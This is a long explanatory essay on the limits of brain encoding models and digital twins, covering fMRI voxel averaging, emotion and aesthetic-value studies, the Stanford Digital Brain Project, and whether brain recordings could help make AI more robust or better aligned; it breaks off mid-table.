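*A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation in brains and machines* (Conwell et al., 2024) compared more than 200 vision models on human brain scans. Models with very different designs and training goals predicted activity in visual cortex about equally well. A researcher who had tested only one of them could easily have taken its high score as evidence for its design.

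The flexibility of ridge regression and the choice of photographs are both part of the explanation. Suppose one model responds to whole faces and another only to eyes. Most faces in ordinary photographs have visible eyes, so the two models make nearly the same predictions. A thousand more such photographs would hardly help to tell the models apart, but a few pictures of eyes without faces, or of faces with the eyes covered, could do so.

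This is a good reply to the pessimistic reading of Conwell and colleagues' result. Researchers may be able to distinguish models that look equivalent on standard photographs by searching for pictures on which the models disagree, as happened with leading models in the Kempner Institute's monkey experiments. Stricter scoring can also help. Researchers can require each voxel to match a single unit in the network, rather than any weighted sum of the network's features, which leaves the regression less room to compensate for differences between networks.

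Both methods require the models to predict different voxel responses to at least one stimulus, so they cannot separate the two imaginary voxels above, whose averages are the same for both edges. A method called fMRI adaptation partly overcomes this limit by using the fact that neurons respond less after prolonged stimulation. If a left-leaning edge stays on the screen, the neurons that prefer it respond less and the average drops. When a right-leaning edge replaces it, the other half of the neurons respond at full strength and the average recovers. In a voxel whose neurons do not distinguish the edges, the average would not recover after the switch. The method can therefore show that a voxel contains neurons with different preferences, but it relies on assumptions about how neurons adapt and does not identify the individual cells.

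The same difficulty applies to biophysical simulations, which are built to estimate quantities that the scanner cannot measure. In the resting-scan study covered by The Brighter Side of News, researchers used each person's fitted simulation to estimate the balance of excitation and inhibition in each brain region. The personal simulation matched the scans better than the group version for all but 19 of the 2,018 people compared, but the estimated balance could still be wrong if another combination of settings fit equally well.

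The researchers therefore compared their estimates with the volume of grey matter in each region, which they had not used in the fitting. In more than 90% of the 6,017 people with this measurement, regions with more grey matter also tended to have higher values of the parameters that govern excitability. The average correlation was 0.266, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation. The estimates are therefore probably not arbitrary, but this is far from confirming that they are accurate. It is still the right kind of check, because evidence about a hidden quantity has to come from a measurement that the model was not built to reproduce.

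### What more hours of scanning buy

More data clearly improves prediction. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained TRIBE v2 with different amounts of film data from each of the four CNeuroMod participants and found that its score rose in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the hours. As a formula:

score = a + b·log₂(hours)

Every doubling of the hours adds the same amount, b. The researchers saw no plateau and suggest that prediction is still some way below its limit.

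Each further gain of b requires doubling the data. The training data contain about 67 hours of scans from each of these people, so the next gain would take 67 more hours per person, the one after that another 134, and the third another 269. The gain from each doubling must also shrink eventually, because no correlation can exceed its noise ceiling.

Larger AI models help in a similar way. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) found that the score rose roughly with the logarithm of the language model's size. A bigger language model can provide a better embedding of a story without any more scanning.

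Lane, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps*, studied how more data affects a different kind of model. They flattened the cortex into a two-dimensional map, turned 2,300 hours of fMRI from the Human Connectome Project into videos of these maps, and trained a transformer to fill in hidden parts. Its performance improved with the amount of data according to a power law, which usually means that each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. This model receives brain activity instead of a film, so it learns patterns in the recordings, whether they come from neurons or from blood vessels. It could therefore fill in a BOLD signal very well while capturing little about the neurons behind it.

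The same limit applies to encoding models. For a voxel with N neurons, the measured response to a stimulus s is, in simplified form:

y(s) = [r₁(s) + r₂(s) + … + r_N(s)]/N + noise

Here r₁(s) is the response of the first neuron, and so on. With unlimited data, the noise averages out and an ideal model predicts the mean of the r values for every stimulus, but it still can't find the individual values. If the first neuron fired two more times and the second two fewer, y would be the same, so repeating the measurement wouldn't reveal the difference. New stimuli don't solve this either. Each new image of the brain gives TRIBE v2 another 20,484 vertex values to learn from, but it also reflects 16 billion new neural responses that nobody measured.

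Long recordings of one person, with many repetitions of each stimulus, can still reveal a weak preference that survives averaging across the neurons in a voxel. Suppose the noise on a single trial has a standard deviation of 4 spikes per second. In the voxel where 52% of neurons prefer left-leaning edges, researchers would need about 2,800 trials with each edge to make the difference of 0.32 spikes per second three times as large as its standard error. With the 28% imbalance that columns can produce, they would need only about 57. Even after 2,800 trials, however, they could not tell a voxel with two opposed groups of neurons from one in which every neuron has the same very slight preference.

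More varied data can also expose mistakes that the current films don't reveal, and more hours from each person make it easier to see how people differ. Both are good reasons to keep scanning, but making each measurement finer requires a different instrument.

### Smaller voxels

A team at Berkeley built the scanner that Sanders describes, the NexGen 7T, from a conventional 7-tesla machine. The NexGen can show features 0.4 millimetres across. Its voxels are slightly narrower than a cortical column and have about 1/91 of the volume of those in the Natural Scenes Dataset.

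Voxels this small can also separate layers of the cortex. The cortex has six layers but is only 1.5 to 4.5 millimetres thick, so an ordinary voxel mixes several of them. In visual areas, the middle layers receive signals from the senses, while the top and bottom layers receive signals from higher areas. By measuring the layers separately, researchers can get indirect evidence about which way information is flowing, even though the BOLD signal is too slow to show which area responded first.

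If this account of the cortical layers is right, an encoding model that receives only the current picture should predict responses best in the middle layers. Extra inputs, such as the earlier pictures and button presses in the Memory Encoding Model, should help more in the top and bottom layers. Testing this prediction requires data that separate the layers, because an ordinary voxel mixes their signals.

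A voxel with 1/91 of the volume gives off about 1/91 of the signal. Averaging n scans reduces random noise only by a factor of √n, so with the same hardware and the same noise per voxel, researchers would need 91², or about 8,300, times as many scans to get equally clean data. In practice they would need fewer, because some noise, such as that from breathing, also shrinks with the voxel, but still far too many to be feasible. The Berkeley team instead built a much stronger gradient coil, which creates the changing magnetic fields used to locate the signal, and raised the number of receiver channels from the usual 32 to as many as 128. The project cost more than $22 million, although later scanners should cost considerably less.

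A voxel containing only 850 neurons still mixes their signals together, and smaller voxels don't make the blood response any faster. David Feinberg, who led the project, told Sanders that scientists may never understand the human brain at the level of its synaptic circuits. He expects the scanner to help researchers study how the cortex is organised at the scale between a single cell and an ordinary voxel.

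### Stanford's 14,000 hours

On 2 November 2026, Stanford University announced the largest attempt so far to combine better instruments with more data. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the Stanford Digital Brain Project plans to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years to train a foundation model. Venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife, Mary Stevens, are funding the project, with additional money from philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai, but Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

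The total is about 31 times the 452 hours used to train TRIBE v2, but it comes to about 140 hours per person, and some of those hours will go to a second type of scanner. TRIBE v2's growth curve is plotted against hours per person, and by that measure the project will provide at most about double what the CNeuroMod participants did. The greater advantage may be that many more people will each provide a long recording.

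The second scanner is a helmet that records MEG with sensors called optically pumped magnetometers. MEG can time brain activity to the millisecond but can't easily locate its source, so the project also needs 7-tesla fMRI (Chan, 2026, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*).

Researchers can combine MEG and fMRI by looking for patterns that the recordings share across many stimuli. Suppose a spoken word evokes two peaks in the MEG signal, one at 100 milliseconds and one at 250, and fMRI shows activity in regions A and B. If the early peak is larger for words that also produce a stronger BOLD response in A, it probably comes from A. Researchers couldn't infer this from either recording alone. The inference is less reliable when A and B respond similarly to each word.

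Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten experimental campaigns. In the first, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. They will do this in fMRI and MEG scanners one after the other, so the researchers can link only the parts of the response that recur in both sessions. A passing thought during the fMRI session, for example, will have no counterpart in the MEG recording.

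The institute calls the most ambitious part of the plan its super-resolution hypothesis. It proposes that if a single model has to match fine fMRI, fast MEG and detailed behaviour at once, the model's internal activity will be more detailed than any of these recordings and about as detailed as what electrodes inside the brain could show.

More data could in principle recover the hidden detail. Infinitely many pairs of numbers add up to 10, but knowing their difference as well leaves only one pair. In the same way, each extra type of recording rules out models that fitted the others. Requiring the model to perform the same tasks as the volunteers would rule out more. For example, a model that has to report the angle of an edge could not rely solely on the voxel whose neurons ignore that angle.

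The hypothesis also holds only if the remaining possibilities resemble each other in their fine detail, and there is not yet much reason to expect that. MEG is an average too, because its sensors pick up the combined field of a great many neurons, and opposing currents cancel. Behaviour constrains what the whole system can do, but a brain could perform the same task with many different arrangements of neurons. Most of the vision models in Conwell and colleagues' study could likewise already do useful things with pictures, yet they still differed internally.

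The researchers could test the hypothesis by using the finished model to predict single-neuron or electrode recordings it was not trained on. Such recordings already exist for people watching films. The institute plans to validate the model with held-out conditions, datasets from other groups and simpler baselines. Electrode recordings would be the most informative of the outside datasets, because a high score on more fMRI and MEG would show only that the model predicts the averages well.

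Daniel Yamins, a Stanford professor working on the project, told Chan that the team also wants to learn where to disturb a diseased brain to move it towards a healthy state. Recordings alone may not be enough for this because, as with Noema, matching the natural correlations between regions would not show that the model correctly predicts the effects of such interventions.

None of this data existed in November 2026, when the team was still waiting for an ethics board's approval to recruit volunteers. The Transmitter reported that questions remained about whether the project was feasible and how useful it would be to science. A later Transmitter article, *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), described neuroscientists as divided over whether foundation models that predict brain responses will help anyone understand how brains work. The sceptics have a good argument about neurons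 because of the limits of averaging, but those limits matter less for learning which regions respond to what or for planning a scanning experiment.

Meta is funding a separate effort with almost the same name. Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Grant from Meta for the Digital Brain Project* (2026) announced it in August as a collaboration with Western University and the University of Glasgow. The groups will also use 7-tesla fMRI, with the narrower aim of improving models of vision. Their data should be finer than the 3-tesla recordings behind TRIBE v2, but the fMRI response will be just as slow.

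### Ranking a twin by what someone measured

Large computer simulations can make these limits easy to overlook. According to The Brighter Side of News, researchers presented a platform in 2024 that simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. They used MRI scans to adapt it to a person, and the simulation reproduced some features of resting brain activity and responded to visual input. But MRI cannot show how individual neurons are connected, so the researchers had to fill in most of that detail from general knowledge and assumptions. The number of simulated neurons reflects the computing power they had and is little evidence of how closely the simulation resembles that person's brain.

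Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by grading twins on what someone has measured, using what they call a "measurement-defined emulation scale". A rough application to the recordings and models covered so far looks like this:

| Recording or model | Finest thing measured | Coverage | New measurements from the same brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron-microscope map of human cortex | Single synapses | About 1 mm³ | Impossible, because the method needs preserved tissue |
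| Mouse visual cortex model | Single neurons | Part of visual cortex | Possible while the mouse is alive |
| Models based on patients' electrodes | Activity around each contact | Usually 100 to 250 sites | Possible during the hospital stay |
| Natural Scenes Dataset models | About 100,000 neurons | Mostly visual cortex | Possible with further scans |
| TRIBE v2 | About 800,000 neurons | Cortex and eight deeper structures | Possible, but the average-person version uses none |
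| Simulation of 86 billion neurons | Features visible in MRI | Whole brain | Possible with further scans |

No row in the table combines fine detail with wide coverage. The simulation ranks at the top by number of neurons but near the bottom by resolution, because its measurements are no finer than a scan's.

The review proposes combining electron microscopy, which would supply exact wiring for small samples, with statistical maps to extend that wiring to larger areas and MRI to adapt the result to one person. This is probably the most realistic way to build a detailed model of an entire human brain. But the finest detail would come from other people's tissue, so the model would be individual only at the scale of MRI. Anna's twin would have the typical arrangement of neurons even where hers differs in ways that no scan can detect.

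Updating involves a similar compromise. In a 2025 study that The Brighter Side of News also covers, researchers streamed electrode recordings from macaques into a brain simulation, which continually adjusted its internal state and could distinguish an awake animal from an anaesthetised one. This simulation is closer to a twin in the strict sense than any frozen encoding model, but it depends on surface electrodes that nobody would implant in a healthy volunteer just to update a model.

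## Do these models capture what people value or how they decide?

Encoding models predict some of the brain's response to emotional material, and brain scans contain a signal that varies with how much a person likes a painting. Neither result amounts to a model of a person's values, and encoding models don't output decisions.

### Feeling, mind-reading, liking and moral judgement

Suppose Anna watches a film in which a man finds a wallet full of cash, hesitates and then returns it. The scene moves her. She can tell that he was tempted. She would like to have that much money herself, and she also thinks that keeping it would have been wrong. All four reactions may change her brain activity within a few seconds of each other, so a film model could predict the combined response without revealing which of them it had captured. Each one needs its own evidence:

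| What the brain may be doing | In Anna's case | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to emotional content | The scene moves her | Activity follows the emotion even after researchers account for the objects, movement, sound and meaning of the scene |
| Representing another person's mind | She senses the man's temptation | Activity follows what the character thinks or feels, even when Anna thinks or feels something else |
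| Assigning subjective value | She would like the money | Activity follows Anna's own ratings or choices, including when they differ from Ben's or change with her circumstances |
| Holding a moral value | She thinks keeping it is wrong | Activity follows her judgement of right and wrong when it conflicts with what she would like, and does so in new cases |

The word "valence" adds to the confusion because psychologists use it for how pleasant or unpleasant something is, which is different from how much someone values it. In *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value*, Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2023) give Edvard Munch's *The Scream* as an example of a picture with a negative emotional tone that a viewer may still like. In their earlier work, a picture's valence was not among the features that best explained how much people liked it.

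### What TRIBE v2 predicts beyond sight and hearing

Several structures that neuroscientists associate with reward and emotion, including the nucleus accumbens and the amygdala, lie beneath the cortex. TRIBE v2 predicts activity in both, but d'Ascoli and colleagues report that its scores in these deeper regions are two to three times lower than in the cortex, though most are still above chance. fMRI picks up a weaker signal deep in the brain, so the lower scores don't show that the model lacks information about reward.

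A score above chance in a deeper brain region doesn't show that the model has captured neural activity there. The eight deeper regions include the lateral ventricles, which are fluid-filled cavities with no neurons, yet d'Ascoli and colleagues found that text and sound together predicted the signal in parts of them. That signal may come from neighbouring tissue, since a voxel at the edge of a ventricle contains both fluid and tissue, or from changes in blood flow. The predicted signal in any small structure could also come from these sources.

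The model also treats the brain as a passive observer, so it lacks inputs that matter for value, such as touch, smell, hunger and what the person is trying to do. If Anna sees a pizza before lunch and again after it, the model predicts the same response both times, although she probably wants it much less the second time. More hours of film would not fix this, because the model would still have no information about whether she had eaten.

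d'Ascoli and colleagues also searched the model's final layer for its main patterns of brain activity. They set the number of patterns to five and found that these resembled known maps for hearing, language, motion, vision and the default mode network. None of them corresponds specifically to valuation, though an analysis limited to five patterns could easily miss one that does.

The strongest hint that TRIBE v2 captures emotion is that it reproduced the contrast between brain responses to sentences about emotional and physical pain. d'Ascoli and colleagues present this as a test of whether the model can isolate regions that process emotion, but the meaning of the sentences could explain the result. A language model gives a sentence about grief a different embedding from one about a broken arm because the two use different words in different contexts. TRIBE v2 had learned from films and stories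 how the brain responds to similar language, so it could predict the difference from the topic alone.

The same explanation may apply to the people in the scanner. A sentence about heartbreak usually describes what someone thinks and feels, while a sentence about a broken arm describes a body. The temporoparietal junction, one of the two regions in the contrast, also responds when people think about other minds. In their next comparison, between sentences and lists of words, d'Ascoli and colleagues call the same region semantic. A better test of emotion would use sentences on the same topic that differ in how strongly they move the reader, and ask each volunteer how they felt.

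### Do ratings of feelings improve predictions for a film?

If the response to a film depends on feelings, ratings of those feelings might help to predict it. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* tested this with 66 people aged 5 to 22, who had watched the short film *The Present* and a ten-minute clip from *Despicable Me*. The researchers predicted each person's brain activity from three sets of features:

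- **Visual features** came from the first stage of AlexNet, which picks up simple properties such as edges and colours.
- **Scene descriptions** were embeddings of sentences that an AI model had written about each frame.
- **Social features** included ratings, by both people and AI models, of how pleasant each moment felt and how well a viewer could perceive the characters' thoughts and feelings. The researchers added the number of people on screen and whether a face was visible.

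The visual features predicted activity best and in the most regions. The descriptions improved predictions in fewer regions, mainly visual areas and a network that directs attention. The social features made no significant contribution in any of the 100 cortical parcels, and on average they made predictions slightly worse.

Poor machine ratings are unlikely to be the whole reason. In *Despicable Me*, the AI model's ratings of pleasantness had a correlation of 0.74 with the average human rating after smoothing, and the social features included the human ratings too. But the test was hard for the social features because the two films lasted only about 13 minutes in total, and there were only six social features for each moment, compared with 128 visual features and 64 from the descriptions. Some of the social information, such as whether a face was present, was also already in the other two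 sets. The people who rated the films were 17 to 28 years old, while the youngest viewers were five, so the ratings may not match how the younger children reacted.

The result therefore shows only that these ratings added nothing to a description of what was on the screen, not that the brain ignores emotion. Even the visual features explained little of any one person's response. In the control network, which helps direct thought and action, they accounted for 1.9% of the variance in the middle age group and less in the other groups.

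The researchers also correlated each rating separately with brain activity, adding a third film, *Partly Cloudy*, which a different group had watched. Across all three films, human ratings of the characters' minds correlated consistently with activity in 12 of 114 regions, while ratings of pleasantness did so in only one. In *The Present*, large parts of the default mode network were more active at unpleasant moments, but *Partly Cloudy* did not show this pattern. A model trained on one of these films could easily learn a link between feeling and brain activity that fails on another. The result for pleasantness was weak even though the researchers had chosen the delay between ratings and scans to maximise agreement between human and machine ratings across the films.

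The ratings of characters' minds may partly measure visible action. Human and machine ratings most consistently matched the same brain activity near MT+, an area that responds to movement, and a character whose thoughts are easy to read is often moving and facing the camera. Scenes in which a character believes something false would make a better test. If Anna knows that the wallet is empty and the man thinks it isn't, activity that represents his mind should follow his belief rather than hers.

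### Thirty-four emotions and 2,181 videos

*The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion Is High-Dimensional, Categorical, and Distributed* (Horikawa, Cowen and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger and better test of whether emotion predicts brain responses. The researchers scanned five people watching 2,181 short, silent videos chosen to evoke feelings. Other people had already rated the videos on 34 emotion categories, such as joy, anger and horror, and on 14 broad dimensions, such as valence and arousal. The researchers used regularised linear regression to predict each voxel's response from either the category ratings or the dimension ratings.

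The categories significantly predicted responses in 73% more voxels than the dimensions did, and they did better in 368 of 370 brain regions. Adding the dimensions to the categories increased the number of predicted voxels by only 1.8%, so nearly everything useful in the dimensions was already in the categories. Part of the advantage could come from having 34 numbers instead of 14. Horikawa and colleagues tested this in the reverse direction, using brain activity to work out which of two videos a person had watched. They got 81.9% right with all 34 categories, 75.4% with random sets of 14 categories and 68.7% with the 14 dimensions, so the number of ratings explains only some of the difference.

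This may also help explain the disappointing film result. The film researchers used pleasantness, one of the broad dimensions, and two continuous stories. A single scale from bad to good groups fear, disgust and sadness together because all three are unpleasant, even though they occur in different situations and evoke different patterns of activity.

Horikawa and colleagues then compared the emotion category ratings with two other predictors of brain activity. One was a network trained to recognise objects, and the other was a set of labels that people had given to the content of each video, such as "cats", "indoor" and "sports". These predicted activity better in many areas, but the emotion ratings did best in several parietal, temporal and frontal regions, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes. These regions are far from the sensory areas in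 the brain's processing hierarchy and combine information from several senses.

Horikawa and colleagues argue that a region should count as encoding emotion, or at least a scene's potential to evoke it, if emotion ratings predict its responses even slightly better than content labels do. This holds only if the labels capture all the relevant content. Suppose a video shows a toddler at the top of a staircase. The labels might be "child", "stairs" and "indoor", none of which indicates that the child is about to fall, but the fear rating reflects that danger. A region that detects danger to other people, without producing any feeling, would respond in line with the fear rating and be mistaken for one that encodes emotion. Embeddings from today's language models would provide a stricter comparison because they contain much more information about a scene than a list of labels does.

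Horikawa and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. The ratings were averages from other people, so the study doesn't establish what the five volunteers felt. Some of the regions whose activity the emotion ratings predicted best also belong to the network for thinking about other minds, so the volunteers may have been judging how someone else would feel. The experiment is good evidence that activity outside sensory cortex varies with a scene's emotional character, but it cannot separate Anna's feelings from her understanding of another person's feelings.

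### From a painting to how much someone likes it

To study subjective value, Iigaya and colleagues asked each of six volunteers to rate 1,000 paintings during 20 scanning runs over four days. Each painting appeared for three seconds, and the volunteer then pressed one of four buttons to rate how much they liked it, from 0 to 3. The numbers changed places on the screen from trial to trial, so a high rating did not always require the same finger movement. The paintings included cubist, impressionist and abstract works, and none of the volunteers had an art degree.

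The researchers started with a model of liking that uses no brain data. It describes each painting by a list of features and adds them up with weights that express the person's taste:

liking of painting i = w₀ + w₁fᵢ₁ + w₂fᵢ₂ + … + wₙfᵢₙ

The f values are features of the painting, and each person has one set of weights w that applies to every painting. A computer calculated simple features such as average hue and brightness. Thirteen people with experience in art supplied four more abstract ones: whether the painting was abstract or concrete, still or dynamic, cold or hot, and positive or negative in emotion. If Anna has a weight of 0.5 for concreteness and Ben has −0.5, making a painting one unit more concrete raises Anna's predicted rating by half a point and lowers Ben's by the same amount. This model includes differences between people, unlike TRIBE v2's average-person mode.

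The model predicted the ratings of all six volunteers better than chance, though more accurately for some than others. A network trained to recognise objects did about as well after the researchers retrained it on people's average ratings of art. Iigaya and colleagues suspect that some volunteers relied on things that no feature captured, such as personal memories.

They then looked for brain activity that followed the features and the ratings. Early visual areas mostly followed simple features such as colour, and later visual areas increasingly followed the abstract ones. Parts of the parietal cortex and the sides of the prefrontal cortex followed both kinds. The volunteer's own rating was most prominent in the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and this signal appeared in all six people. The researchers propose that the brain breaks a painting down into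 features and combines these into a single value.

The order of those steps is less certain than their locations. When a volunteer was looking at a painting, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex rose and fell with activity in the parietal and lateral prefrontal areas that tracked the painting's features, but showed almost no link with activity in the visual areas. The analysis had already removed the effects of the features and ratings, and the pattern was very different in the intervals between trials. This fits the idea that the parietal and lateral prefrontal areas pass information to the medial one. But as with Adeli's Noema model, correlations don't establish cause, and Iigaya and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't show direction. Electrodes in all these areas could at least show which responds first.

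Iigaya and colleagues also warn that activity elsewhere in the brain can look like a value signal when it only reflects a visual feature. Suppose Anna likes bright paintings, so her ratings correlate with brightness at 0.5. A patch of her visual cortex correlates with brightness at 0.6 and has no other connection with her taste. Its activity will correlate with her ratings at 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, and a researcher who looked only at ratings could mistake the patch for a value region. If Ben prefers dark paintings, the same patch in his brain will seem to signal dislike. Researchers can detect this mistake by measuring the features as well. When Iigaya and colleagues did so, the value signal in the medial prefrontal cortex remained.

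Attention could also be mistaken for value, since people may look harder at what they love. But Anna may also look harder at what she hates, so an attention signal would be strong at both ends of the scale, while a value signal would rise steadily from 0 to 3. Iigaya and colleagues therefore added reaction times and each rating's distance from the average to their analysis, and they still found the value signal in all six people. This is the best evidence here for subjective value in the brain, but it covers only how much six people liked paintings that they did not have to buy, keep or give up.

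### Would choices alone do as well?

A rating is not yet a decision. To get from one to the other, researchers commonly assume that a person is more likely to choose the option with the higher value:

probability of choosing A over B = 1/(1 + e^(−β(v_A − v_B)))

Here v_A and v_B are the values of the two options, and β measures how consistently the person picks the higher-valued one. If Anna's predicted ratings for two paintings are 2.5 and 2.0 and her β is 2, she should choose the first about 73% of the time. This calculation doesn't require a brain scan, because researchers can estimate the values from her earlier ratings and β from her earlier choices.

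An encoding model cannot add much to a prediction of Anna's choice, however accurate it is, because it computes her predicted brain response from the picture. Anything the predicted response reveals about her choice must come from the picture or from what researchers already knew about her when they fitted the model.

Predicting brain responses as an intermediate step could still be useful when data on choices are scarce. If the brain represents paintings in a form that makes liking easy to compute, a model that uses that form might learn Anna's taste from 50 ratings instead of 500. Researchers could test this by training one model to predict liking from ordinary image embeddings and another to predict it from predicted brain responses, with the same small number of ratings. Iigaya and colleagues' results suggest that the advantage may be modest, since an ordinary image network already predicted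 liking about as well as their brain-inspired list of features.

Measured brain activity is different, because it can contain things that are in neither the picture nor the earlier choices. Anna may be hungry, tired or reminded of a holiday. To find out whether a scan helps, researchers would compare two predictions of choices that neither model has seen:

gain from brain data = score with choices, stimuli and scans − score with choices and stimuli

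Iigaya and colleagues used ratings to explain brain activity. They did not set out to measure how much brain activity improves predictions of ratings. Their study shows where signals related to liking appear, but not whether those signals would help predict what a person will choose.

Brain data might be more useful for explaining a choice than for predicting it. Anna might pick a painting because she loves it or because she thinks it will sell for a high price. Her choice would be the same, but the brain activity leading up to it might differ. Researchers could also learn her reason by asking her, or by telling her that the painting has no resale value and seeing whether she still wants it. To be useful, a scan would have to do better than these cheaper methods, or work when people can't or won't explain themselves.

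A model of someone who acts needs further inputs, because the value of an option depends on the alternatives, the person's goals and what they expect to happen next. Iigaya and colleagues point out that people may value the same painting differently when they are choosing a gift. Horikawa and colleagues suggest that future studies of emotion use games and social interaction. The model that won the photograph competition received button presses as an input, so it did not predict which button a person would press.

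### From brain activity to a person's values

Suppose an encoding model predicts strong activity in the medial prefrontal cortex when people see a certain advertisement. This may not mean that they value the product. Concluding that they do would be a reverse inference, which means working backwards from activity in a region to the mental process behind it. Researchers could be drawn to this kind of inference in practice, since Horikawa and colleagues mention product evaluation as a possible use for their emotion decoders.

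Inferring valuation from a region's activity is only as reliable as the region is selective. A hypothetical region might be active in 80% of situations in which people judge what something is worth, and in 40% of all other situations. If one situation in five involves such a judgement, the region is active with valuation in 16% of all situations (0.8 × 0.2) and without it in 32% (0.4 × 0.8). Only a third of the situations in which the region is active then involve valuation, even though it usually responds when people value something.

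Brain responses related to emotion, thinking about other minds and value overlap considerably. Horikawa and colleagues found that emotion ratings predicted activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex better than visual features or content labels did, and they note that this region is also part of the network for thinking about other minds. Iigaya and colleagues measured a value signal in the same part of the brain. A strong response there could therefore mean that Anna is moved, that she is thinking about somebody else's feelings or that she likes what she sees. Detailed patterns of activity may distinguish these better than the overall level does, but researchers have to show this with experiments that vary one while keeping the others fixed. An encoding model trained on ordinary films has few such cases in its training data.

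Averaging across people is a bigger problem for models of value than for models of the face area, where people respond alike. If Anna strongly likes abstract paintings and Ben dislikes them just as strongly, their value signals may cancel out, and a model of the average person would predict no particular reaction. Researchers who study values often want to know about such disagreements.

Even a perfect prediction of how much Anna wants something wouldn't show whether she endorses wanting it. Someone who is trying to stop gambling may feel a strong pull towards a casino and wish it would go away. A value signal that tracked the pull would accurately reflect what the person wants at that moment but would be misleading about how they want to live. Which of the two counts as the person's real values is partly a philosophical question that brain data can't settle. The data could help describe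 the conflict if researchers also asked people what they wanted on reflection, asked again on other days, and recorded what they did when acting on their answer meant giving something up.

None of these experiments measured moral values. The nearest results come from the emotion study, where Horikawa and colleagues tried to infer each of 34 emotion ratings from brain activity. They consistently failed only for envy, contempt and guilt, and the last two are closely tied to judgements of wrongdoing. The researchers think they failed partly because too few of the videos evoked these emotions. That is plausible for guilt, which usually concerns something a person has done, so watching videos in a scanner may rarely evoke it.

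A convincing test would separate moral judgement from liking while keeping the picture the same. Anna could rate a painting, learn that it was looted from a family during a war, and then say how much she likes it and whether a museum may keep it. Her liking might hardly change while her moral judgement changed completely. An encoding model that received only the painting would predict the same brain response before and after. A model that also received the story could predict a difference, but researchers would still have to show that the difference followed Anna's own moral judgement, and that this held for new paintings, stories and people.

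## Could a model of the human brain help make AI safer?

A model of the human brain might help make AI safer, but there is little evidence for this so far. When researchers trained language models on brain scans of people making moral judgements, the models did not get better at moral questions. The experiments with brain data that have succeeded improved models' language skills rather than their values.

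The fullest case for the idea is the roadmap by Mineault and colleagues. The Amaranth Foundation, which funds neuroscience, released it, and many of the contributors work in the field, so they have an interest in the answer, though they are open about their doubts. They use a framework from the AI company DeepMind that divides AI safety into robustness (coping with unexpected inputs), specification (getting a system to do what people mean) and assurance (checking that it does). Human brain recordings could help mainly by showing how to copy robust perception, serving as training data for AI systems, and helping to build models of human thinking.

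### Copying robust perception

People are hard to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make an AI system fail. One such picture looks like a chihuahua to a person, but an image network confidently labels it a microwave. The plan is to use sensory digital twins to find the source of this robustness, then build it into AI systems. The last step is the weakest, because developers can already train networks on adversarial examples, which is more direct. Mineault and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation, with a robust artificial network standing in for the brain. Under attack, a small network with ordinary training got 45% of answers right. A network that also learned to match the robust network's internal activity got 62%, and one trained on adversarial examples got 68%. Combining the methods added at most about one percentage point to adversarial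 training alone. In a second test, with small colour photographs, noise in the robust network's activity reduced the benefit of matching it and eventually removed it. This is discouraging for fMRI, which is noisy, although an accurate encoding model could help by predicting the activity without the noise.

### How much recording would it take?

Mineault and colleagues collected results from ten studies that modelled single neurons in the visual cortex of mice and macaques. They found that accuracy rises with recording time t along an S-shaped curve:

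share of explainable variance = 1/(1 + e^(−(a·log t + c)))

The constants a and c differ between brain areas. The researchers extended the curves and estimated that explaining 80% of the explainable variance would take about three hours of recording in macaque V1, eight in mouse V1 and 26 in macaque V4. These are best-case figures, because the test pictures were generally similar to the training pictures.

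The estimates don't apply to human fMRI. Mineault and colleagues think it would be more feasible to build a model from recordings of macaque neurons and then adapt it to human scans than to train one on fMRI directly, because each voxel averages the activity of many neurons and because different models can fit the same data equally well. If the brain's robustness depends on how individual neurons work together, a model could predict every voxel and still lack the robustness that developers want to copy.

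One proposal is to improve a large language or speech model using brain scans from a few people, each scanned for at least tens of hours and ideally hundreds. The CNeuroMod film recordings already fall within that range, but we can learn little about how a person would make a difficult choice from their response to *Friends*.

### Training an AI system on brain activity

Researchers normally fit only the weights of an encoding model and leave the network that supplies the embeddings unchanged. In brain-tuning, they also adjust the network so that it predicts brain responses more accurately, as Vaidya and colleagues did with WavLM. They can then discard the encoding model's weights and use the adjusted network for other tasks.

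Mineault and colleagues compare this to process supervision, in which developers train a model on the steps towards an answer as well as the answer itself. Suppose Anna and Ben both say it would be wrong to keep a lost wallet, but Anna is thinking of the owner and Ben is worried about getting caught. An AI system that learned only from their answers would treat them as identical, although Ben's reasoning would allow him to keep the wallet when nobody is looking. If their brain activity reveals this difference, a system trained on that activity as well could learn to distinguish their reasons.

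For this to make an AI system safer, the scans must contain the difference between Anna's reasoning and Ben's, training must transfer that difference to the network, and the network must rely on it when acting in new situations. The first condition is doubtful because researchers have not yet isolated a moral value in a person's brain activity. Even if the scans contained the difference, training might not transfer it, because the network is rewarded for predicting the whole response, and much of that response comes from reading the words and picturing the scene.

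### The moral-judgement experiment

In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) tried this approach. They used fMRI recordings from a 2013 study in which people read short scenarios about moral, immoral and neutral actions, then rated each action on a four-point scale. The scenarios included deliberate and accidental wrongs. They reduced each scan to 1,024 brain regions and trained language models to predict the activity in those regions.

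They used four models from the BERT family, with between 108 million and 864 million adjustable numbers. They trained some copies on the scans, some on everyday moral questions from a benchmark called ETHICS, and some on both. They then measured how accurately the models answered new ETHICS questions and how well the models' embeddings predicted held-out brain activity. For three of the models, they report these average correlations between predicted and measured activity:

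| Model | Before fine-tuning | After training on ETHICS and scans |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.217 | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.173 | 0.156 |
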